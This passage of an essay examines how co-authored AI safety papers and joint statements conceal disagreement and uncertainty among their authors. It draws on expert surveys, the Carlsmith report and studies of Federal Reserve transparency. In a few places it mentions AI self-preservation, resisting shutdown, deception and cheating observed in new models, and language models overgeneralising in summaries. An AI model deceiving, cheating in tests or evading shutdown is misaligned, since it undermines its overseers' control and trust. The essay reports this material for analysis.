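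Adding conditions can also win support. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing AI far more capable than people, to last until there was broad scientific consensus that such systems could be built safely and strong public support for building them. These conditions probably make the statement easier to sign, because they rule out a permanent ban that many researchers would reject.

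That objection came up when campaigners privately circulated a different short statement in favour of banning superintelligence, mostly to safety researchers outside the leading companies. Some agreed with its message but refused to sign, and the campaigners replied to their reasons in an online debate. Several objected to the wording because they found a term ambiguous, wanted their own main concern included, or feared that the ban would be permanent or had no clear way to end. Others said that they weren't really experts, that they preferred to stay out of public view, or that endorsing a policy called for more deliberation than endorsing a statement of fact. Some wanted to save the field's limited political influence for a crisis.

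The campaigners answered that nearly everyone would prefer different wording, and that any change would mean asking all the existing signatories again. They thought people could sign an imperfect approximation of their views if it contained nothing they believed false, and publish their caveats elsewhere. But they accepted that people had good reason not to sign a statement that failed to capture their views. One critic said the campaigners should have asked the researchers whose signatures they most wanted what they would be willing to sign before writing the sentence. The critic believed, from memory, that the 2023 statement had taken a lot of this kind of work.

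If the campaigners' standard is common, a signature here, as on the *Science* warning, shows that the signatory accepts the sentence and is willing to be publicly associated with it, but not which reasons persuaded them. A missing name shows even less, because the person may have disagreed, agreed but been shy, or never been asked. The campaigners also suggested that hesitant researchers could promise to sign once enough of their peers had. Such promises may well reveal support that people had kept quiet about, but they also make some signatures depend on others.

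Signing a statement is better evidence of belief when the signatory could lose something by it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking a government to prepare to slow their own industry, so they probably meant it. But a signatory could want the tools built without wanting them used yet.

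## What do safety researchers say when they speak for themselves?

A signature on a joint text doesn't show how sure the signatory is, but survey respondents can give a number. In several surveys, people who work on AI have estimated how likely a catastrophe is or when very capable systems will arrive. These questions are mostly about the world as a whole, so the answers can't be compared directly with how confident a safety proposal sounds. Someone who gives catastrophe a 25% chance might be 80% sure that their own published method will help, or only 10% sure. The answers do show how much the people who write and sign joint texts can disagree.

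### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

People who work at the same company may agree on some subjects with little bargaining. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The questions were about capabilities and jobs, not safety, but they suggest that a company paper that assumes very fast progress probably reflects what most of its authors believe.

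Experts as a whole agree much less about which dangers matter most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5%. If everyone had picked at random, each area would have received 12.5%. These experts could easily agree that AI poses serious risks, but nearly three quarters of them left the most common choice out of their top three.

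The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from a panel that answers questions about AI every month. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave almost the same answers.

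The institute also tracked how many people changed their minds. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance, and 264 experts and superforecasters did so again nine months later. Of these, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. One point separates electricity from agriculture on this scale, so some of the 74% may have changed their minds quite a lot.

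Earlier answers from the panel show why a median is not enough. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which can be very large. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a range of 2027 to 2195 for the arrival of superintelligence. When a joint paper calls an arrival date "highly uncertain", as DeepMind's approach paper does, readers can't tell whether every author is unsure or the authors are fairly sure of different dates.

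The respondents most like the people who write safety proposals were 59 attendees of a 2026 summit for leaders in the field, who agreed to have their answers published. In February they estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ran from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%. Some of the spread comes from different interpretations of "disempowerment". One respondent didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, while another seemed to make no such exception and doubted that people could control something far more intelligent.

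A critic complained that the organizers had invited people partly for their outlook and had given them memos to read, so the results mostly amplified existing voices. One of the organizers agreed that they had selected the group for its views but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos. If the critic is right, the attendees are more alike than researchers in the field as a whole, yet their estimates still span 90 percentage points.

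*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares safety researchers with other AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
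|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so it seems that only seven of them rated the statements. Seven ratings that average 1.29 add up to 9, which is too low for even one person to have agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. A joint paper by these seven could firmly reject that claim without anyone compromising. But most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported the survey, so their agreement may not extend to the rest of the field.

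Across all groups, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. Some people who think the risks are generally overstated could therefore still sign a joint statement calling for concern.

Field also found that people who knew less about safety research tended to worry less, and suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. But the correlations are weak (about -0.2 between familiarity with two safety concepts and the belief that risks are overstated), and people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about it.

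People seem to enter the field partly because of what they believe. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI describes a group of forecasters, roughly "junior AI professionals", of whom three quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. The questions differ, so the gap is only approximate. Still, when a team forms because its members are worried about AI, they don't need to negotiate over expressing that worry in a paper's introduction.

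### What eight people at DeepMind thought in 2022

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team each marked how far they agreed with a list of arguments by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that advanced AI would end in catastrophe. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives their individual opinions, with comments but no names, alongside the team's own summary. The eight said at the time that they weren't speaking for DeepMind.

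The team mostly agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and mostly rejected the idea that people can't learn the cautious habits of mind the problem requires. The table shows some of the arguments they disagreed on. Not everyone commented on every argument.

| Argument | Ratings given with the comments |
|---|---|
| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | Three unclear, one mostly disagree |
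| Building only weak or narrow AI won't be enough | Two agree, three disagree |
| Developers can't give a system particular inner properties or verify them | One agree, two mostly agree, two mostly disagree |
| An advanced AI's thinking will be utterly alien | One agree, two unclear, one disagree |

The team's "we" can be compared with what individuals wrote about Yudkowsky's argument that someone must use AI to perform a "pivotal act", a large task that stops anyone else from building a system that destroys the world. The summary says "we" think it necessary to end the period of acute danger but don't agree with the "pivotal act" framing. Of the five people whose comments appear, one mostly agreed with the argument, two marked it unclear and two disagreed. Yet all five had reservations about a single dramatic action or about relying on AI to carry it out. The summary expressed their common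 view quite accurately, but a reader would not guess from it that one of them mostly agreed with Yudkowsky.

The team noticed in its own ratings that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the danger, and many of them chose a middling answer such as "mostly agree" or "unclear". The team concluded that it should have collected separate scores for the statement and its implications. A word like "promising" similarly combines separate judgements.

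Readers also can't tell from the published ratings whether any one person held all the opinions in the summary. The team sorted each row from agreement to disagreement, so a column doesn't correspond to a person. The most common answers could add up to a position that none of the eight held, as can happen with majority votes on separate claims.

### Eight weeks of argument

Co-authors who disagree at first might come to agree by talking. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended them.

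They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Their median estimates barely moved:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The other side's arguments had little to do with even that modest change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

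Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might settle the dispute. One of the best was whether outside evaluators would find AI systems capable of acting autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

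The two groups came much closer to agreeing on a broader question. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example through a major fall in population or very low well-being. The median concerned participant gave 40%. The groups could have written a joint sentence about that risk that roughly matched what both believed.

The two groups could also have jointly written that the risk this century is unacceptably high, which would have hidden that their probabilities were more than a hundredfold apart. One sceptic said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another participant thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

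Field's survey found a similar result with a much shorter exercise. Participants read a brief passage, usually a warning about advanced technology, and rated the statements again. Their opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Neither study involved people who had chosen to work together or had to sign a common text, so co-authors may persuade each other more often. But if 80 hours of discussion can leave such a large gap, a team's agreement on a sentence is weak evidence that its members hold the same view.

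### Jan Leike alone and with OpenAI

If bargaining among authors makes joint texts sound more optimistic than their authors are, the same people should sound less sure when they write alone. Jan Leike is a good test case because he has written about his optimism for years, under two employers. In 2022, while at OpenAI, he published an essay, shared in a forum post as *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, that argued for the approach and answered common objections.

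In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research, then use it to work out how to align superintelligence. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) gives the deadline as four years. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI*, the company said it was "not guaranteed to succeed" but was "optimistic that a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem".

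On the 80,000 Hours podcast that year, Leike said of the approach, "I think it's pretty likely going to work, actually". One reason he gave was that checking a piece of work is often easier than producing it, which should help people supervise AI systems that do research. His forecast sounds at least as confident as OpenAI's announcement, which said only that a focused effort *can* solve the problem.

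Leike's case therefore counts against the idea that co-authorship inflated his confidence. A simpler explanation is that he believed in the plan, and that OpenAI chose him to help lead the team partly for that reason. The comparison is limited because Leike may have written much of the announcement himself, and because it doesn't show what Sutskever thought.

He also stayed optimistic after leaving OpenAI in 2024, so the company's review of its employees' statements can't be the whole explanation. In January 2026, by then at Anthropic, he published *Alignment is not solved*, whose subtitle says the problem "increasingly looks solvable", and wrote that he was more optimistic than he had ever been. His main evidence was that successive Anthropic models had behaved better in automated tests during 2025. He also reported that his colleagues had spent a good part of the year working on how to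 supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge, and had made little progress.

Leike's confidence had not risen steadily. He wrote that earlier in 2025 he had been "getting pretty nervous" about signs of deception and cheating in new models, and had put his worries in an internal memo that "didn't age well". A reader who compared the January essay with a joint paper from the previous spring could easily have attributed the difference in tone to negotiation between co-authors, when Leike had simply changed his mind.

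### Evan Hubinger and Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher at Anthropic, published a more worried essay in late 2025. He thought current models were fairly well aligned but that developers had not yet faced the hardest problems, such as overseeing systems whose work people can't check. He is the essay's only author, but he adapted it from an internal document and thanked 19 people, including Leike, for discussions and comments.

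Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 sounds much more reassuring. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic claimed that its model Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, so the risk from the model automating research was very low. One person could sincerely have written both texts, because Anthropic was assessing one existing model and Hubinger was mainly worried about future ones.

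The risk report is also unusual because its joint wording followed from individual opinions. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they were no longer informative, so the company based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Readers can at least see that "very low" depends on what a small number of employees thought.

Hubinger and Leike agreed on most of the substance. Both thought current models were in fairly good shape, that nobody had yet solved the problem for superhuman systems, and that using AI to do alignment research was a good plan. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a personal essay from March, similarly describes alignment as improving, but not fast enough for the rising stakes. This agreement suggests that a joint paper with the same mixture of progress and worry could simply report a shared view. The three essays aren't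 fully independent, though, since researchers in this field read and talk to one another.

Hubinger and Leike would have had more trouble agreeing on a tone. Leike wrote that an automated alignment researcher was "in sight", while Hubinger stressed that people still needed to work on the hard problems themselves. A joint text could have included all the facts they agreed on and still sounded too hopeful to Hubinger or too gloomy to Leike.

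Readers disagreed about how confident Hubinger's essay sounded, even though it had a single author. One took it to mean that researchers were on a pretty good track to solving alignment. Another agreed with the content but objected to a tone he found optimistic, and a third thought Hubinger was too pessimistic.

The probabilities in the essay don't settle how worried he was either. Hubinger described three ways in which a model might become misaligned. He gave the first, that early training on text produces a misaligned model, a 1–5% chance, and he put the chance of catastrophe below 50% for each scenario. Suppose the first has a 3% chance and the three are independent. If the other two have a 10% chance each, the total risk is:

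1 − (0.97 × 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 21%

If they have a 40% chance each, it is:

1 − (0.97 × 0.60 × 0.60) ≈ 65%

Both totals are consistent with what he wrote.

### Solo statements have audiences too

A researcher who writes alone doesn't need co-authors' approval but may still want something from readers. Leike was leading a new team when he gave his 2023 interviews, and sounding confident may make it easier to recruit. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Greenblatt may well believe that figure, but it is also an argument for making the effort. A reader who missed the conditions would think he is much more optimistic than he is.

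Fortune (September 2026) described AI company employees who left in protest and asked former colleagues whether they wanted to keep building a technology that could cause catastrophe. Giving up a job suggests that they mean what they say, but people trying to persuade others to quit also have a reason to stress the danger and omit their doubts.

Leike's 2025 memo was probably closer to a private record than any of these statements, since he wrote it for colleagues before he knew how the year would turn out. He told outsiders about it himself after he had become more hopeful. Researchers may find it easier to disclose a worry once it has passed, so memos about current worries may be less likely to become public.

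## How should these papers be read, and how could they be written better?

Few readers will ever see an internal memo like Leike's. They have the published paper and whatever its authors have said elsewhere, and they must decide how far to let it change their own minds. It helps to work in this order:

1. Write down the exact claim: what the authors say will work, on which systems, under what conditions and by when.
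2. Compare the abstract with the body and the limitations. Where they differ, go by the most detailed version.
3. Find out who drafted the text and who only signed it. The acknowledgements or a note on contributions may help.
4. Look for statements and forecasts that the authors have made separately, and check the dates.
5. Look for a result that would change the authors' minds. If they don't name one, try to think of one.
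6. Decide how much the wording should shift your own estimate.

### Trying it on a real abstract

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", by Dalrymple and colleagues, is a good test because its abstract is bold. According to the abstract, the methods "aim to produce" AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, which is a goal and not yet a result. A safety proof holds "relative to the world model", so a system with a valid proof could still do harm if the model left something out.

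The abstract's boldest claim is that the approach is necessary and the main alternatives are inadequate. Someone could agree that only a proof would give enough assurance and still think that nobody will manage to build a good enough world model, so the claim is not a forecast, though it is easy to mistake for one. A careful reader would also rely on the body of the paper, which allows for other routes to such guarantees.

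Two of the 17 authors led the drafting, so a reader shouldn't count the other 15 names as further assessments of whether the approach will work. The international report that Bengio later chaired is useful on the limits of such proofs, but it is weak evidence of his own confidence, because a chair's job is to summarize the field.

The abstract describes no result that would count against the approach, so readers have to think of one themselves. For example, a team could verify a modest system that operates in the real world, run it for a year, and count the harms its world model didn't predict.

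The last step is to compare how likely these authors were to write so confidently if the approach will work with how likely they were to do so if it won't.

new odds = old odds × (chance of these words if it works / chance of these words if it fails)

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% credence (odds of 1 to 9) that the approach will produce useful guarantees for highly capable systems. The authors had already been working on versions of the approach, so they would probably have sounded confident whether or not it works. If the chance of their sounding confident is 90% if it works and 75% if it doesn't, the ratio is 1.2, and the reader's credence should rise to about 12%. Now suppose instead that a team demonstrates the method on a real system, and that this success was four times as likely if the approach works as if it doesn't. The same reader should go from 10% to about 31%. The numbers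 are invented, but the example shows why a reader should spend more time on a paper's evidence and arguments than on how confident it sounds.

### Hidden beliefs and AI summaries

Even readers who know how co-authors settle their wording are guessing if they assume, without further evidence, that a cheerful paper's authors are privately worried or a cautious paper's authors are privately hopeful. The critic who read DeepMind's phrase "novel risks from superintelligence" as an admission did so reasonably, but the paper's lead author said he had meant something else. In an online discussion of such disputes, one commenter described replacing "I think the author meant X" with "this reads to me as saying X". Readers are in a position to make the second claim because it is about the text. Asking the authors is better still, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found.

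Many readers now first encounter a paper through an AI summary, which may omit its qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models generalized the results more broadly than the original texts did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. For example, a summary might describe a treatment that "was effective" in one group of patients as one that "is effective". In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people.

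Those models are now old, and the texts were not safety proposals. The experiments on defensive writing showed that newer models can err in the opposite direction when they revise a paper, so a reader can't apply the same correction to every summary. The safest way to do the first step in the list is to copy the claim from the paper itself.

### What authors could publish instead

Authors could save readers much of this work. The remedies below reveal different things, and some of them cost very little.

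| Remedy | What readers would learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for a named claim | How likely the team thinks a checkable outcome is | It looks more exact than it is, and one figure hides disagreement |
| A table of authors' credences, without names | How far the authors differ | Readers can't ask the doubters why, and colleagues may guess who they are |
| The same table with names | Whom to ask and, eventually, who was right | Junior authors may copy senior ones |
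| A dissent note | What an objector thinks is wrong | The objector has to go public, and readers may take everyone else's silence for agreement |
| A separate commentary | One author's full reasoning | It takes extra work, and many readers won't find it |
| Reviewers' probabilities | What informed outsiders think | The result depends on who is invited and who agrees to publication |
| A statement of how sure the authors are, and why | Which evidence their confidence rests on | It is another joint text, so the authors may bargain over it too |

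Joe Carlsmith's 2021 *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* combined several of these. Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, divided the path to an existential catastrophe into six steps, gave each one a probability and multiplied the probabilities. He put the result at about 5% by 2070 and called it a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate". About a year later he raised it to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary by other writers.

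Open Philanthropy also asked outsiders to review the draft. Carlsmith published the reviews in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, with replies and a table of the reviewers' probabilities and main objections. Two reviewers stayed anonymous. The table omits an academic economist who wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

Publishing the numbers exposed a problem with the method. One reviewer's answers for the separate steps multiplied to 0.4%. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, this reviewer was "a little surprised by how small this number turned out to be", having expected something closer to a couple of percent. Small changes to each step can produce a gap of that size:

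0.4⁶ ≈ 0.4%

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

A person who lowers each of six answers from 50% to 40% cuts their product by almost three quarters. Some reviewers thought the breakdown itself encouraged low estimates, because it lists events that must all happen for a disaster to occur. A breakdown could instead list what must go right to avoid one. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, said his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his answers. Authors who break a claim into steps should therefore also estimate the overall probability directly, and explain any difference between that estimate and the product.

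The numbers also made disagreement more specific. One commenter on the draft pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe means being 95% confident that there won't be one, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". The commenter could not have made that objection to the word "promising". But Carlsmith wrote his report alone, and a team that published only its reviewers' probabilities would still not show readers the disagreement among its own members.

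### What happened when a committee's debates became public

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States, provides the best evidence on whether people would still disagree openly if they knew that outsiders would find out. Nineteen officials take part in its discussions and twelve of them vote. Between 1970 and 2008, 22% of the recommendations that members voiced differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents, according to Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) likewise warns that a lack of dissent doesn't mean a lack of disagreement.

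Staff recorded the meetings to help them write the minutes, and nearly all members believed the recordings were later erased. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that transcripts had survived. Under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish them after five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said when they knew it would become public.

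Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, made that comparison for meetings from 1989 to 1997. They coded whether each member spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate, and found that members were less likely to do so after 1993, even after adjusting for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Formal votes provided a check, because the Fed had always published them. In a later summary, *The cost of central bank transparency*, they report that releasing the transcripts had no effect on votes.

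*How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) gives the raw counts for voting members, excluding 1993.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on the proposal | 325 | 320 |
| Spoke against it | 48 (15%) | 27 (8%) |
| Voted against it | 35 (11%) | 13 (4%) |
| Spoke against it but voted for it | 27 | 16 |

Spoken disagreement fell by about six percentage points. Dissenting votes fell by about seven, although members had always known that their votes would be public. These raw figures suggest that members may also have had less to disagree about after 1993, which Meade and Stasavage's adjustments are meant to account for.

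The data have also needed correction. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, originally reported that voting members disagreed with Greenspan's rate proposal 28% of the time. The corrected figure is 11.8%, which is consistent with the counts above. For nonvoting members, the correction lowered the figure from 34% to 19.3%. Meade wrote in the correction that the article's main conclusions still hold, but didn't say whether the error affected the 2008 study.

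Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, question how much harm publication did. They object that Meade and Stasavage studied a short period in which disagreement was already low and new members were more moderate. They searched the transcripts from 1978 to 2007 for words associated with reasoning. Such words appeared in 14.3% of sentences before the change and 18.6% after it, but the rise began when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. After they controlled for leadership and other factors, publication had no significant effect. However, they measured reasoning instead of disagreement, and members could give plenty of reasons while avoiding open disagreement with the chairman.

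Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, found that members made about 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions in the policy discussion after the change, but used more numbers. Members with less experience at the Fed, who had more reputation still to earn, reacted differently from their senior colleagues. They used less dissenting language, but they also seem to have prepared better, and their choice of topics had more influence on what others discussed. Hansen and colleagues judge that the better preparation helped at least as much as the conformity hurt.

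Iaryczower and colleagues also found less disagreement on average after 1993. They used a statistical model to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. Members did better overall under openness than under secrecy, mainly because they suppressed their biases to look competent and impartial. In booms, they did better under secrecy. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, since nobody can observe directly which policy was right. Still, they suggest that less dissent doesn't always mean worse decisions.

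A group may also move its arguments out of outsiders' view. Swank and colleagues quote Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, who described the governors' meeting the day before the FOMC met as "a much truer give-and-take". Co-authors who expected outsiders to read their comments on a draft could just as easily settle their disagreements by phone.

Sweden's central bank tried a stronger form of disclosure in 2007, when it began naming speakers in minutes that appeared about ten days after each meeting. Apel, Blix Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) found in *The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee* that members explained their positions more fully, interacted less and referred more often to their own past views. Referring to past views could help readers follow a member's reasoning, but it could also make members slower to change their minds. Swedish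 members expect to disagree in public and to vote as individuals, so American results may not apply to them, and results from either country may not apply to co-authors.

These studies are about publishing what people said during a debate. A table of credences would show only how confident each person was, and a team could keep its arguments private. Publishing only the table seems safer, particularly if someone outside the team collects the numbers before drafting starts.

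### The case against more disclosure

The most common objection to stating probabilities as numbers is false precision. An author who writes "25%" may have no good reason to prefer it to 15% or 40%, and a reader may treat it as a measurement. Carlsmith addressed this by stating how unstable his estimate was, and a range would also convey this. Leaving out the number is still imprecise, because people in Budescu's experiments attached very different probabilities to the same words. Authors who write a vague sentence can't know what probability each reader will infer.

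The pressure on junior authors is harder to deal with. A doctoral student may not want to print 10% beside a supervisor's 75%, and the less experienced members of the FOMC became more guarded when their words were going to be public. Leaving out the names helps in a team of ten but not in a team of two, where each author knows which number is the other's. Small teams could publish a range instead, or leave the estimates out if one member objects.

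Critics can also quote a number without its conditions. "Researchers give their own safety method a 25% chance" would make an unkind headline, even if 25% is an excellent chance for a difficult problem. People also ridicule extreme numbers. When one of Carlsmith's reviewers put the overall risk at 0.00002%, a commenter "guffawed". Another replied that very low credences are fine in principle, since anyone dividing their belief among millions of possibilities must give most of them tiny probabilities. But that commenter agreed that some of the reviewers' figures looked ridiculous. Experiences like this could teach people to give moderate answers whatever they believe.

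A team that publishes an estimate of 25% may also lose funding to a rival that calls its method promising. Conferences could reduce that disadvantage by asking every team for an estimate, perhaps in the checklist that NeurIPS authors already fill in. But authors who want their papers accepted might inflate their estimates.

The added length is a smaller worry. If six authors each state their confidence in three claims, the resulting 18 numbers fit in a short table in an appendix. Most of the work would go into agreeing on claims precise enough to attach numbers to, and a team that can't do this would learn that its claims are still too vague.

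Anonymous estimates of confidence in one or two central claims would probably be worth the effort for most teams. Names, dissent notes and commentaries make more sense as options for authors who want them.

### Clear words and defensive ones

Safety researchers have argued about similar questions on their own forums. One objects to a common defence of mistaken papers, that the author was only being "sloppy" and really meant something else. In the researcher's example, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good performance, keep trying to maximize their rewards after training. The researcher thought this was wrong, but a friend replied that Bengio and colleagues only meant that training selects for systems that score well.

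The researcher once spent thousands of hours on theorems about systems that maximize reward, and now considers that work misguided. The researcher argues that readers believe what is on the page, whatever its authors meant. Authors should therefore take responsibility for how a reasonable person would read them, and respond to confusion by saying plainly what they meant. Accepting the excuse that the wording was "sloppy" also helps dishonest authors, because nobody can disprove it.

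Several people replied that authors can't make everything precise or foresee every reading, and that an error matters little if the argument doesn't depend on it. One sensibly suggested that an author may fall back on a corrected claim if it supports the conclusion as well as the original did. If "our method will scale" becomes "our method might scale" under questioning, the case for adopting the method is weaker, and the authors should say so. Another pointed out that experts sometimes believe things because of years of scattered experience that they can't turn into a short argument. They may then invent a tidier justification for the paper. Saying that the confidence comes from experience would be more honest and more useful to readers.

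A second essay, on a forum for people who try to do good effectively, criticizes defensive writing, or wording chosen to protect the writer's reputation. The author admits to writing "I claim this is" where "this is" would be just as informative. Once such phrases are normal, anyone who leaves them out looks arrogant, so writers add more. Newcomers become afraid to publish, and readers have to work through unnecessary disclaimers.

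Commenters agreed about the pressure but sometimes disagreed about how to respond to it. Some said that arguments without modest phrasing are received worse, so a writer who drops it may lose readers who would have benefited. Others warned that con men are also good at sounding confident, and that readers want to know whether a strong claim comes from an expert or a beginner. One proposed that writers state at the top how sure they are.

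The essay's author resolves part of this dispute by distinguishing two kinds of writing. One offers ideas for readers to test, so a bold error does little damage. The other reports what an expert believes so that readers can rely on it, as they would on a doctor's advice. Officials and funders are likely to read a safety proposal in the second way, so it should keep hedges that report real doubt. Readers learn what to check from a hedge like "This may fail if the model learns to recognize planted errors", whereas "We do not claim that this solves every problem in AI safety" only guards against an accusation that few people would make.

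### Rewriting the sample sentence

The invented sentence from the start was "We believe this method is a promising route to overseeing systems more capable than us." Suppose its six authors have run one experiment, in which people using the method caught 80% of the errors planted in an AI system's work. They could begin by limiting the claim to what they know:

> People using this method caught 80% of the errors we planted in the work of a system less capable than they were. We have not tested it on more capable systems, and we think that test is worth funding.

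This separates the result from the hope that it will scale, and "promising" has become a recommendation about money. It doesn't tell a funder how likely the next test is to succeed. For that, the authors need a forecast that someone can check:

> We think there is a 25% chance that, by the end of 2030, people using this method will catch at least 80% of planted errors in the work of a system that outperforms them at the same task.

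The 25% is the median of the authors' separate estimates. To show their disagreement, they could add:

> Before drafting, we separately put this chance at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 75%. The two most optimistic of us expect errors to stay easy to check as tasks get harder. The other four expect more capable systems to make mistakes unlike the ones we planted. A trial using a stronger system's own errors would change most of our estimates.

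A funder who reads this knows which experiment to pay for. If the author who estimated 5% is a student who would rather not be identified, the team can replace the individual estimates with "from 5% to 75%" and leave the rest of the text unchanged.
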